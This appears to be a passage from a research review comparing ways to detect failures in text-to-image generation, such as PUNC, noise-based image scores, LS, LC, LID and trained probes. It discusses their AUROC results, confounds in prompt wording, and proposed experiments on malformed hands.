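As in the LC/PHFE test, the labels describe the prompt rather than the picture. The wording of the prompts is also a problem, because GPT-4 wrote the ordinary ones and LLaVA-NeXT wrote the OOD ones. One microscopy prompt includes "The image you've provided appears to be", which could lower the score however good the picture is. Describing the original microscope photographs in the same way would show how high a perfect picture could score.

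The choice of vision-language model also makes a large difference. According to the supplement to *Towards Understanding and Quantifying Uncertainty for Text-to-Image Generation*, the average AUROC for microscopy was 0.91 with Molmo, 0.69 with LLaVA-NeXT and 0.47 with Llama 3.2. Averaging the scores from three vision-language models raised the AUROC of another version of PUNC from 0.84 to 0.91 for textures in PixArt-Σ.

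Scores that compare images with one another did worse on average for microscopy and remote sensing, and their direction was unreliable. One of them adds noise to the generated picture, denoises it and measures how much it has changed. With Stable Diffusion XL, a version of this score had an AUROC of 0.18 for microscopy and 0.85 for remote sensing. These values are far from chance in opposite directions, so no single cutoff could work for both. The same could happen with LS, whose direction nobody has tested on a comparable range of unfamiliar subjects.

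PUNC is better suited to detecting missing content than broken structure. A vision-language model may describe a six-fingered hand as an open hand, which matches the prompt. Asking the model how many fingers are visible would be a stronger baseline for structural errors, provided it can count fingers reliably.

### A comparison on the same pictures

None of these studies compares its method with LS, LC or LID on the same images. Their published AUROCs cannot be used to rank the methods either, because they are for different tasks: detecting below-median scores, unusual prompts and malformed hands.

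The trained probes clearly take less computing time because they use activations or attention weights that the generator calculates anyway, while LID needs extra network evaluations and LC needs many complete runs of the sampler. But LID and LC need no training pictures, which could matter for rare failures with few labelled examples.

Researchers could use human labels for pictures from several impossible prompts to train a probe on some subjects and test it on others. They could compare the probe with LS, LID and a vision-language model that answers specific questions about anatomy. They should also test an existing ImageReward probe to see whether general quality prediction already catches these errors. Adding LS or LID to the probe's score would then show whether geometry provides any information that the hidden features lack.
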